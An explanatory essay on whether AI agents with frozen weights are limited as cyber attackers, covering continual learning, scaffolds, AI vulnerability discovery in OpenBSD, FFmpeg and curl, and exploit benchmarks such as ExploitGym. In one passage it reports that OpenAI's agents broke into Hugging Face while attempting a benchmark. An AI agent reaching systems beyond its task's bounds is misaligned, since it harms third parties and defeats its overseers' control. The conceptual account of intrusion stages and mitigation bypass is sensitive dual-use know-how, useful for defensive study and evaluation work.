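# Offensive cyber operations by AI agents whose weights do not change

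## What a frozen-weight attacker is, and why it might be limited

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to get into other people's computers or networks without permission, usually to spy, steal data or do damage. People used to do all the thinking in these operations and leave the repetitive work to software. AI agents now do some of the thinking. In an agent, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) receives a goal, runs commands on a computer, reads the output and picks the next command.

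A human who spends three weeks inside a company's network becomes a better intruder, with habits and hunches they did not have before. An AI agent with frozen weights does not change in this way, because its developer set the numbers that determine its responses before release, and nothing that happens during the operation alters them. This difference may matter a great deal, since one can argue from it that some targets must be beyond the agent's reach. Evaluating that argument requires a few terms, first from machine learning and then from computer security.

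### How a model with fixed weights acts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs become useful. The model's knowledge of subjects such as programming languages or network equipment ends up spread across the weights. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) divides a model's life into a training phase, which encodes knowledge in the weights, and a later phase in which the model processes new inputs. Wilf-Townsend noted in December 2025 that the coding company Cursor updated one specialised model several times a day, but that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot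 it did well does not change its weights. If a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, the company's software has looked up stored notes.

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models have windows of one or two million tokens. Everything the model learns about a particular job is stored there and is lost when the session ends.

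A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, splits up tasks and stores results. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. The model reads the longer context and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats, often many hundreds of times. The agent's behaviour therefore changes during an operation even though its weights do not, because a command that failed at step 40, for example, is still in the context at step 41.

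Long operations overflow the context window, so the scaffold summarises or drops older material. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent has saved it in an external record, meaning notes, files or a database it can reload. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this arrangement to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones, and rely on diaries and whiteboards. The comparison is fair about where the memory is stored, but it understates how useful the record is, because an agent in effect rereads three hundred pages before every decision, which no patient does.

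A frozen-weight agent, then, is a model that acts through tools and whose weights stay the same for the whole operation. Subramani and Arike, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, list the parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates while it is in use. Take the weights off their list and four remain:

- the context, which fills with the results of earlier commands
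- the external record, where the agent might keep a list of machines and accounts it has found
- the scaffold, for example the rules by which it divides a job among several copies of the model
- the tools, since an agent that can program can write itself new ones.

Such changes can be large. SICA, an experimental coding agent, rewrote its own scaffold in response to test results and went from solving 17% of the problems on a programming benchmark to 53%.

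An agent counts as frozen during an evaluation but not during a training run. In training, AI companies let agents attempt tasks and then adjust the weights according to how the attempts went. A single attempt may well use one set of weights from start to finish, but what happens in it shapes the weights behind later attempts. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with evaluators working on a fixed snapshot. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were under evaluation, so they count as frozen.

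### The stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as a programming error or a storage server left open to the public. An exploit is working code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take most of the effort, since many flaws only crash a program. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know about it. Intruders can often do without zero-days, because many organisations are slow to install existing fixes.

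An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, when the intruder learns which machines at the target face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The intruder then gains initial access through an exploit, a stolen password, or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. This gives the intruder control of one machine or account, rarely the one that matters, and typically with few rights on it. The intruder therefore looks for ways to gain more rights and to move to other machines in the same network (lateral movement). After finding the valuable data, the intruder copies it out, preferably without setting off an alarm. The time an intruder spends in a network before someone notices is called the dwell time.

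In practice, the order is less tidy, because each newly compromised machine exposes a part of the network that was invisible from outside, and reconnaissance starts over. An intruder therefore keeps learning about the target until the end. Much of this information exists only inside that organisation, so it could not have been in any model's training data.

### Knowing the target and having the skill

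"Learning about the target" can mean gaining target knowledge or gaining skill, and the two are easy to confuse. Target knowledge is facts about one network or program, such as its hosts, accounts and software versions. Skill is the ability to act on those facts successfully.

Suppose a locksmith has to open an office in a building she has never visited. She learns from the floor plan that the office is on the third floor, behind a make of lock she has opened a hundred times. All she lacked was target knowledge, and she got it by reading. Now suppose the lock instead works on a principle she has never met, and no manual describes it. The plan still shows her where the door is, but it doesn't help her open it. She has to work out a new technique during the job by probing the mechanism, forming ideas about it, and being wrong several times.

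A frozen-weight agent can clearly do what the locksmith does with the plan, because language models are very good at using a document placed in their context. The doubts concern the strange lock, but even there the line between learning a new skill and using an old one is blurry. A good locksmith might work out the new mechanism from principles she already knows, remember it long enough to open the door, and forget it within days. Much of what looks like new skill may be old skill applied to new facts, and how much of hacking is like that is an empirical question.

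### What counts as learning

Subramani and Arike call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment, which is close to a yes-or-no question. Its effectiveness as a continual learner is a matter of degree, and depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from the updates, and how well it keeps the abilities it already had.

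On this definition, it does not matter which component is updated. A file of lessons that a coding agent rereads at the start of every session counts as learning. So does a very long context, even if it is later deleted, because a lesson only has to last as long as it is useful. Proponents of this definition still regard both as weak forms of learning. A context is eventually lost, and a note has no effect until it is loaded back into the context. The model also has to work from the note as text every time, whereas a person who has made the same mistake five times no longer needs the reminder because the lesson has become instinct.

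The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines continual learning more narrowly, as changes to the weights, which excludes looking something up in a document or in a memory of past chats. This distinction matters in practice because people can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The narrow definition is also the useful one for questions about frozen weights, since under the wider one an agent with frozen weights counts as learning if it keeps notes.

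### The argument for a limit

The following argument is reconstructed from a general debate about continual learning, whose participants are mostly thinking about office work and scientific research.

1. Breaking into an unfamiliar network takes knowledge or skill that training did not supply.
2. The agent cannot use what it meets during the operation well enough without changes to its weights.
3. Nothing outside the model supplies the missing learning.

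It follows that frozen-weight agents can break only into targets that resemble what they were trained on. Wilf-Townsend comes closest to discussing hacking when he suggests that learning during use might let a model do something it previously could not, and gives a cyberattack as his example. He does not estimate how much models can do without such learning.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but "knowledge or skill" covers two different things. If the missing item is target knowledge, training did not supply it, since no training set contains this week's account names for a company's accounting department. But it is hard to believe that using this knowledge requires new weights, because the agent can simply read the list. If the missing item is skill, the need for new weights is more plausible, but it is far from obvious that training left a gap, since most companies run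 the same few operating systems and many of the same products. The argument needs something that is both absent from training and hard to learn from text. Such things may exist, but the argument needs a real example, and the strange lock is only an analogy.

### Whether context can stand in for learning

Most of the general debate is about whether reading and note-taking are enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later, as Transformer recounts. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. The writers Nathan Lambert and Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that it mattered so much. Lambert expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable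 from human learning, and Mowshowitz expected models to be transformational even without continual learning.

Subramani and Arike give the most specific reason for thinking that context falls short. They write that language models seem quite bad at handling large amounts of interrelated complexity in the context window, and that this limits how many new insights a model can reach and build on without weight updates. A thousand separate facts are no great problem, since the model can find the one it needs, but it is harder to work with a thousand facts that each change the meaning of the others. A big corporate network can be like this, because who may log in where depends on group memberships, which depend on other groups, which depend on a merger nine years ago. In their thought experiment, a model has no modern science in its training data. One would expect to get useful scientific ideas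 out of it far more easily by training it on modern science than by filling an enormous context window with recent papers.

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model drawing inferences from its context can only choose among hypotheses it can already represent, and that a larger context window adds none. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a weaker claim, that learning in context probably recombines representations the model already has, while weight updates could form new ones.

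These arguments are serious, but it's less clear that they apply to breaking into computer systems. Byrnes is concerned with open-ended scientific progress over long periods, and Patel with the gap between today's models and a truly general intelligence. An intruder can succeed with much less ability, because it needs only one way in and can fail many times first, provided nobody notices. Subramani and Arike themselves allow that a context lasting for all of a months-long task would be persistent enough for that task.

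Two benchmarks from 2026 with similar names measure how well models learn from new material in their context. The first, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts. Experts wrote the contexts and filled them with material that models are very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the solve rate fell below 1%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest kind of task, where a model has to infer a law from experimental data or work within a simulated environment. This kind of task most resembles probing an unknown system. The longest input was 65,000 tokens, so lack of space did not cause the failures. The models often ignored information they had been given.

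The scoring behind those low figures is strict. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, and the average task has 16.6 rubrics. A model that passed each rubric 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Whether 92% is good enough for an intruder depends on the consequences of the failures. A wrong step hardly matters if the intruder can retry it, but one that alerts the defenders may end the operation. GPT-5.1 is also several generations behind the models of autumn 2026.

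*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve representative scaffolding methods scored little better on the same benchmark than putting the full text in the context. Yet 95.5% of the requirements the paper examined could in principle be traced to the task or its context, most of them to an explicit statement.

The second benchmark measures improvement with experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give an agent a sequence of related problems and compare its average reward $\bar r_{\text{kept}}$, when it keeps its history, with its average reward $\bar r_{\text{reset}}$, when it starts afresh on each problem. The normalised gain is

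$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward. A gain of 0 means that experience did not help, and a gain of 1 means that it closed the whole distance to a perfect score.

One of the six tasks is a fair small-scale model of what an intruder faces after getting in, though it doesn't involve security. The agent must answer forty questions about an unknown database, with up to fifteen exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a mistaken belief early and keep it despite feedback.

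The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, reached a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself reached 18.2%, and ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% at the highest cost of all. An October 2026 copy of the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has slightly different values, with a top gain of 24.1%, and no newer models. All twelve systems on it show a positive gain, so agents with frozen weights can learn on the job, at least in the broad sense of learning. They may still learn too little, but this is hard to assess because the organisers are still working out how well humans do. A gain of 25% would be close to a competent analyst's if she gets 30%, but far below it if she gets 90%.

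Unlike either benchmark, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares notes with weight updates. It tests eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights. Methods that only rewrite the model's instructions or notes fell short in most settings. One of them, GEPA, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain when the sequence moved on to biology. This may not be much of a handicap for an attacker interested in a single network. The attacker can discard its notes before the next job without losing anything stored in its weights.

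The setting closest to an intrusion in that study was a chain of actions in a web mail application, where each step depended on the results of the previous one. On three-step chains, a playbook of notes raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on chosen data, raised the smaller model's score from zero to 40.0%. Both approaches helped at every length, but both were close to failure at ten steps, which is very short for an intrusion. These models are tiny by current standards, and the paper warns that larger ones might behave differently. The results are decent evidence that notes and weight updates do different jobs, but we can't infer much from them about where a frontier model would get stuck.

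### Whether learning can come from outside

The remaining premise is that nothing outside the model makes up the shortfall. It gets the least attention in the general debate, though the argument relies heavily on the assumptions behind it.

The argument that a frozen-weight attacker is limited depends on the agent working alone and on its weights staying fixed between operations as well as during them. Neither has to be true. A person can supply judgement where the model lacks it, as people did in the espionage campaign reported in November 2025. After a failed attempt, attackers can fine-tune the model and try again if they control its weights, or wait for the developer's next release if they don't.

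Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained in March 2026 that AI systems stop learning once deployed and then depend on human experts to collect data and rebuild them, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. The criticism seems right, but it also describes how these systems do get new learning from outside, though slowly and expensively.

The argument would no longer hold if models began to update their own weights during use. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google researchers have published two designs in this direction. Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, and Hope has layers that update at different speeds. In the from-scratch tests that *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes,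 the largest versions had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, which is very small. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less.

Without such a breakthrough, how much frozen weights limit an attacker depends largely on whether the attacker can wait for a newer model. If an agent gets stuck in a network whose owners will notice it within days, a model released months later won't help with that intrusion. An attacker who can return with the newer model is only delayed.

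## Finding unknown flaws in software

The argument for a limit starts from the claim that training did not supply everything an intruder needs. Software that a model can read or run is a good test of whether training supplied the skill, because the files already contain the knowledge of the target. Zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about, make the test stricter because they cannot have been in the training data, whereas a model that reproduces a published flaw may only be remembering it. Anthropic's security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), give this as a main reason for turning from benchmarks of old flaws to the search for new ones in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

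### The search loop

The basic method is trial and error. The scaffold starts the program on an isolated machine that also holds its source code, and gives the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent reads some of the code and forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the program never checks the length of an incoming message. It then runs the program on an input that should cause trouble if the hypothesis is right. If nothing happens, the agent drops the idea or looks more closely with a debugger. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and supplies an input that demonstrates it.

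Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of this loop in parallel. To keep the copies from finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they started each one on a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and they started with the files rated 5. Finally, a fresh copy of the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

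The weights carry nothing over from one run to the next. On the thousandth run the model knows no more about the program than it did on the first, whereas a person who had gone through the same code a thousand times would know it by heart. Repetition makes up for some of this. If one run finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

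$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent finds a flaw in one run out of a thousand on average, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. No human researcher would work at those odds, but an agent can because each run costs little. A person or a program must then pick out any successful run from the thousand.

### A crash as the judge

Software can pick out the real flaws in one large family, memory-safety errors, which happen when a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. These errors are common in operating systems and browsers, whose code is mostly in languages that don't prevent them. A checking tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it makes such an error, which gives a clear test of whether an input triggers one. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out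 to be real.

Experienced researchers learn which suspected flaws are worth investigating by spending many hours on ones that turn out not to be real. An agent that can quickly test a suspicion has less need of that judgment, since a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

A crash still needs interpreting, and specialists spend much of their time working out which ones matter. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, describes a case involving zlib, a heavily reviewed compression library. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber judged that reading the code again would probably lead nowhere, so it set up fuzzing for around a dozen parts of the library, sending them many odd inputs and watching for crashes. One test produced a crash, but the model worked out that no realistic program would put the library in the state the crash required.

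Other flaws never cause a crash. In a logic flaw, the program runs but does something its designers meant to forbid, such as letting a user log in without a password. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI to search open-source software for flaws, lists a typical example from Boulder, a program for issuing website certificates, which let a deactivated account keep placing orders. Finding such a flaw requires knowing what the program should do. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish intended from actual behaviour, but they concede they have no near-perfect check for flaws of this kind.

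False alarms then become a serious problem. PentesterLab reports that Joseph Thacker and a partner built a bot to find flaws in web applications, and that roughly 80% of its raw findings were wrong. Adding a second agent solely to disprove the first one's findings reduced this to around 60%. The targets and models differed from those in the Firefox work, but the missing check probably explains much of the difference between this 60% and the Firefox work's rate of zero.

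### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

Models were finding real zero-days well before 2026. In autumn 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and browsers. Google's researchers had shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to find related flaws that the changes had not fixed. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The seven finalists' systems combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

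In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's skill at hacking, the company gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues describe several flaws that the model found. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In total, a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system.

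These are hand-picked cases. In a broader test, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and the worst crash from each run was graded on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest steps, against about 250 to 275 for each of its two predecessors. Under 9% of its runs succeeded, so the method relies heavily on volume.

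The model doesn't always need a program's source code to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues had it reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search both the reconstructed code and the compiled programs. They report that it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. None of these flaws had a public fix at the time, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's statement that they existed.

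### How many of the finds hold up

The reported totals are very large, but most come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical in severity.

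Far fewer had led to a fix. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, quoted Anthropic's public dashboard on the same date, when 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects had been patched. Anthropic said this was because checking and fixing flaws takes human labour, and some maintainers (the people who look after an open-source program) had asked it to slow down. This is plausible, and it means that the number of patches depends more on the maintainers' time than on the model's skill. Better evidence of that skill comes from organisations that searched their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

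In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. His second point is fair. The first, if true, would further weaken the argument from frozen weights, because many models would then share Mythos’s skill at finding flaws.

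In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's records nearly five months after the launch. He reported that the claimed total had risen to 26,153. The public ledger listed 2,736 of these, including 202 that projects had fixed and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

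Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because withdrawals outnumber fixes. But the 245 withdrawals are only 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if 91% of the findings were real. Most of the other entries are still waiting for a verdict, and withdrawing a report may well take less time than fixing a flaw. The ledger is consistent with either a good model and slow maintainers or a much worse model, and many more verdicts are needed to tell which.

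Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers, who know their programs best, seem to rate flaws as less severe than hired reviewers do.

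### What happened at curl

The fullest record from maintainers who receive flaw reports concerns curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining about long, confident reports, written with AI, about flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying cash rewards for reports in January 2026, according to *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* by the security company Sophos. Sophos' own engineers spent part of a weekend on a vivid report that turned out to be entirely made up.

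Within months, good reports had become a heavier load than junk ones. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer an issue, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and nearly all of them showed signs of AI. Around 15 to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, as high a share as before AI. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told him they saw the same trend. By late May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he was counting more than one report a day and describing unprecedented pressure on his team. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could recover.

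Mythos Preview did rather poorly on curl. Its scan of the project's 178,000 lines in May listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that after several hours of work, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl, so the easy finds were gone, but Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos searched at a more advanced level than those tools.

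The scan had not found every flaw in the code, either. A Trail of Bits engineer, working with OpenAI, searched for a week and found 22 issues. By Stenberg's weekly mail of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a vulnerability. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, and *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) credits six to AISLE, a company that searches code with AI. Most of the 18 were presumably present in the code that Mythos had scanned a few weeks before. So a clean result from one model is weak evidence that a program is sound, or that AI cannot find the flaws that remain, since another system may find them within weeks.

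Curl kept receiving vulnerability reports in the autumn. In October Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including only the third of high severity since 2021. He did not name who found that one. In November an automated Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as non-issues. The patch proposed for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability that the email described.

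These figures help explain why Anthropic and its critics disagree about similar results. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real defect, which almost matches Anthropic's rate for valid findings. But only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities by the project's standards, which it had recently raised. The model reads code well but overestimates the importance of the flaws it finds. An attacker using it would therefore also waste time on flaws that can't be exploited.

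By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with the roughly 50 that Stenberg had forecast in April. He doesn't give the share found with AI. He estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them. Most of the other 67 were probably flaws that a memory checker would not have flagged, so finding them took much more than watching for crashes.

### The flaw in phpIPAM

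A small test that PentesterLab reported in July 2026 comes closer to showing why a search fails. Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses that contained an undisclosed flaw. Strix, an autonomous agent, missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it on only some attempts, while a model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time.

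The successful model's scaffold led it through the program file by file, using 120 million tokens. The model was not necessarily more capable than the others, because almost every model that Zhang tried identified the flaw once it reached the right file, but the others did not reach it reliably. Fixing this required no change to the weights, only a more thorough scaffold and about twice as many tokens as Strix had used.

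This is a single, minor flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), its entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists a severity of 2.3 and notes that an attacker needs access to an interface that is off by default. But the same scaffold later found an unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours, so the first result was probably not a fluke.

### New facts and old skills

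A zero-day is a mistake that nobody knew a program contained, but the skill needed to find it may be decades old. The OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check on a number with a comparison that goes wrong for extreme values, and the FFmpeg flaw came from a counter that could grow too large for the table storing it. Security courses teach both kinds of mistake. The OpenBSD flaw was hard to spot because the missing check did damage only when combined with the second error, under conditions that looked impossible. Finding it took careful reasoning, but no technique that would have seemed strange to a good researcher in 2010.

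Stenberg's experience agrees with this. In May he wrote that AI tools had found more flaws in curl than any earlier tools, but only new instances of known kinds of error. He attributes their advantage largely to breadth. They can detect where code contradicts its comments, and they can use details of network protocols and third-party libraries. Training supplies that sort of knowledge. Mythos's scan of curl also used the project's published list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants, so it got its hints about curl in particular by reading.

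Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and they attribute the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the skill carries over from ordinary programming, and there is less reason to expect the model to need a separate skill for each new program.

None of the flaws described here took a new class of technique to find, but the public record is thin. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos found had no patch in April, so Anthropic withheld their details, and most remained unpublished nearly five months later. The searches also favour flaws that show up close to a single file, because each run starts from one. An agent may follow the code elsewhere, but a flaw that arises from how a dozen components interact would be a harder test, and closer to the interrelated complexity that Subramani and Arike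 think models handle badly. People who have worked on a system for years may have an advantage there. Counts of vulnerabilities can't settle this, because they leave out any flaw that every model has missed.

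## Turning a flaw into a working exploit

A search for flaws often ends with an input that crashes a program, but an intruder usually wants more, such as running their own commands or reading private data. Getting there can take several steps, each giving the attacker a little more control over the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that demonstrating a flaw proves that someone can reach it, which is much less than proving that an attacker could do harm with it.

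The makers of operating systems and browsers assume that some flaws will always remain, so they add protections that limit what an attacker can do with them. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target. A sandbox isolates a risky part of a program, such as the part of a browser that runs code from web pages. An attacker who takes over that part still has to escape the sandbox, which may require a second flaw.

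Exploits are also fragile. The effect of a memory error depends on what lies next to the damaged spot, which varies with what else the machine is doing. Some flaws appear only when two operations overlap at the right moment. An exploit that works one time in five is a success in a laboratory, but on a real target the failed attempts may crash the server and alert its owner. Even a reliable exploit may fail on the next version of the program, because a small change in the code can alter something it depended on. The attacker therefore needs detailed knowledge of the target, and can get some of it only by trying things on the target.

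### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 898 challenges built from real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

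To succeed, the agent must run code with rights it should not have. It proves this by submitting a secret string, stored in the target, that only such code can read. A second AI agent acts as judge. It reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the exploit used a different flaw or reproduced a published exploit. The judge that scored Claude Mythos Preview's attempts agreed with human experts on 56 of 58 sample cases.

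Each model had one two-hour attempt at each challenge, with the targets' standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

These figures probably understate what the models could do to a real target, where an intruder could use any flaw that worked. Mythos Preview obtained the secret string in 226 challenges and GPT-5.5 in 210, often through a more useful flaw they found near the assigned one. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, since Wang and colleagues don't have a reference solution for every challenge.

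In a separate test with six hours per challenge, the better model, Mythos Preview, was still solving new challenges well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview's weights did not change during the test, so its later successes came from further attempts and from what it had already put in its context.

The kernel challenges come closest to requiring skill learned on the target. Wang and colleagues explain that other processes disturb the kernel's memory, that a crash gives little feedback, and that each kernel build may need its own strategy. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. These rates are low, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only repeat known procedures.

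Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI ran its own two models without a time limit, so their scores are not directly comparable with the two-hour results. But extra time is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because all the models Wang and colleagues tested had solved only 239 challenges (27%) between them, even counting the six-hour runs. The newsletter article *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while attempting ExploitGym.

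### With the protections switched on

Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with standard protections on. Most of them failed.

| Challenges solved | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. GPT-5.4 kept three of its 54, and the remaining models kept none.

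Frozen weights may not explain this fall, even though address randomisation works by hiding information about the target. When randomisation is off, an agent can work out the relevant addresses on its own copy of the program, but when it is on, the agent has to get them from the running target during the attack. In at least some of the 45 successes, Mythos Preview must have either done this or managed without the addresses.

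The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the skill to get past a protection, or the flaw may have offered no way past it, in which case a human expert would also have failed. Scores from human experts on the same challenges would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark has none.

Several of the successful attempts got past the protections with methods that security researchers had already published. This looks like the pattern in zero-day discovery, where known skills uncovered new facts. Cheng and colleagues describe one case that goes further, from ExploitBench, a different benchmark with 41 old V8 flaws. Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written a public exploit,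 and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique, so the model probably worked it out for itself.

Models' familiarity with the target may still inflate their scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the benchmark uses old flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that these had appeared in the models' training data. It therefore built a second version using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version, or 11.5% when OpenAI allowed it more steps.

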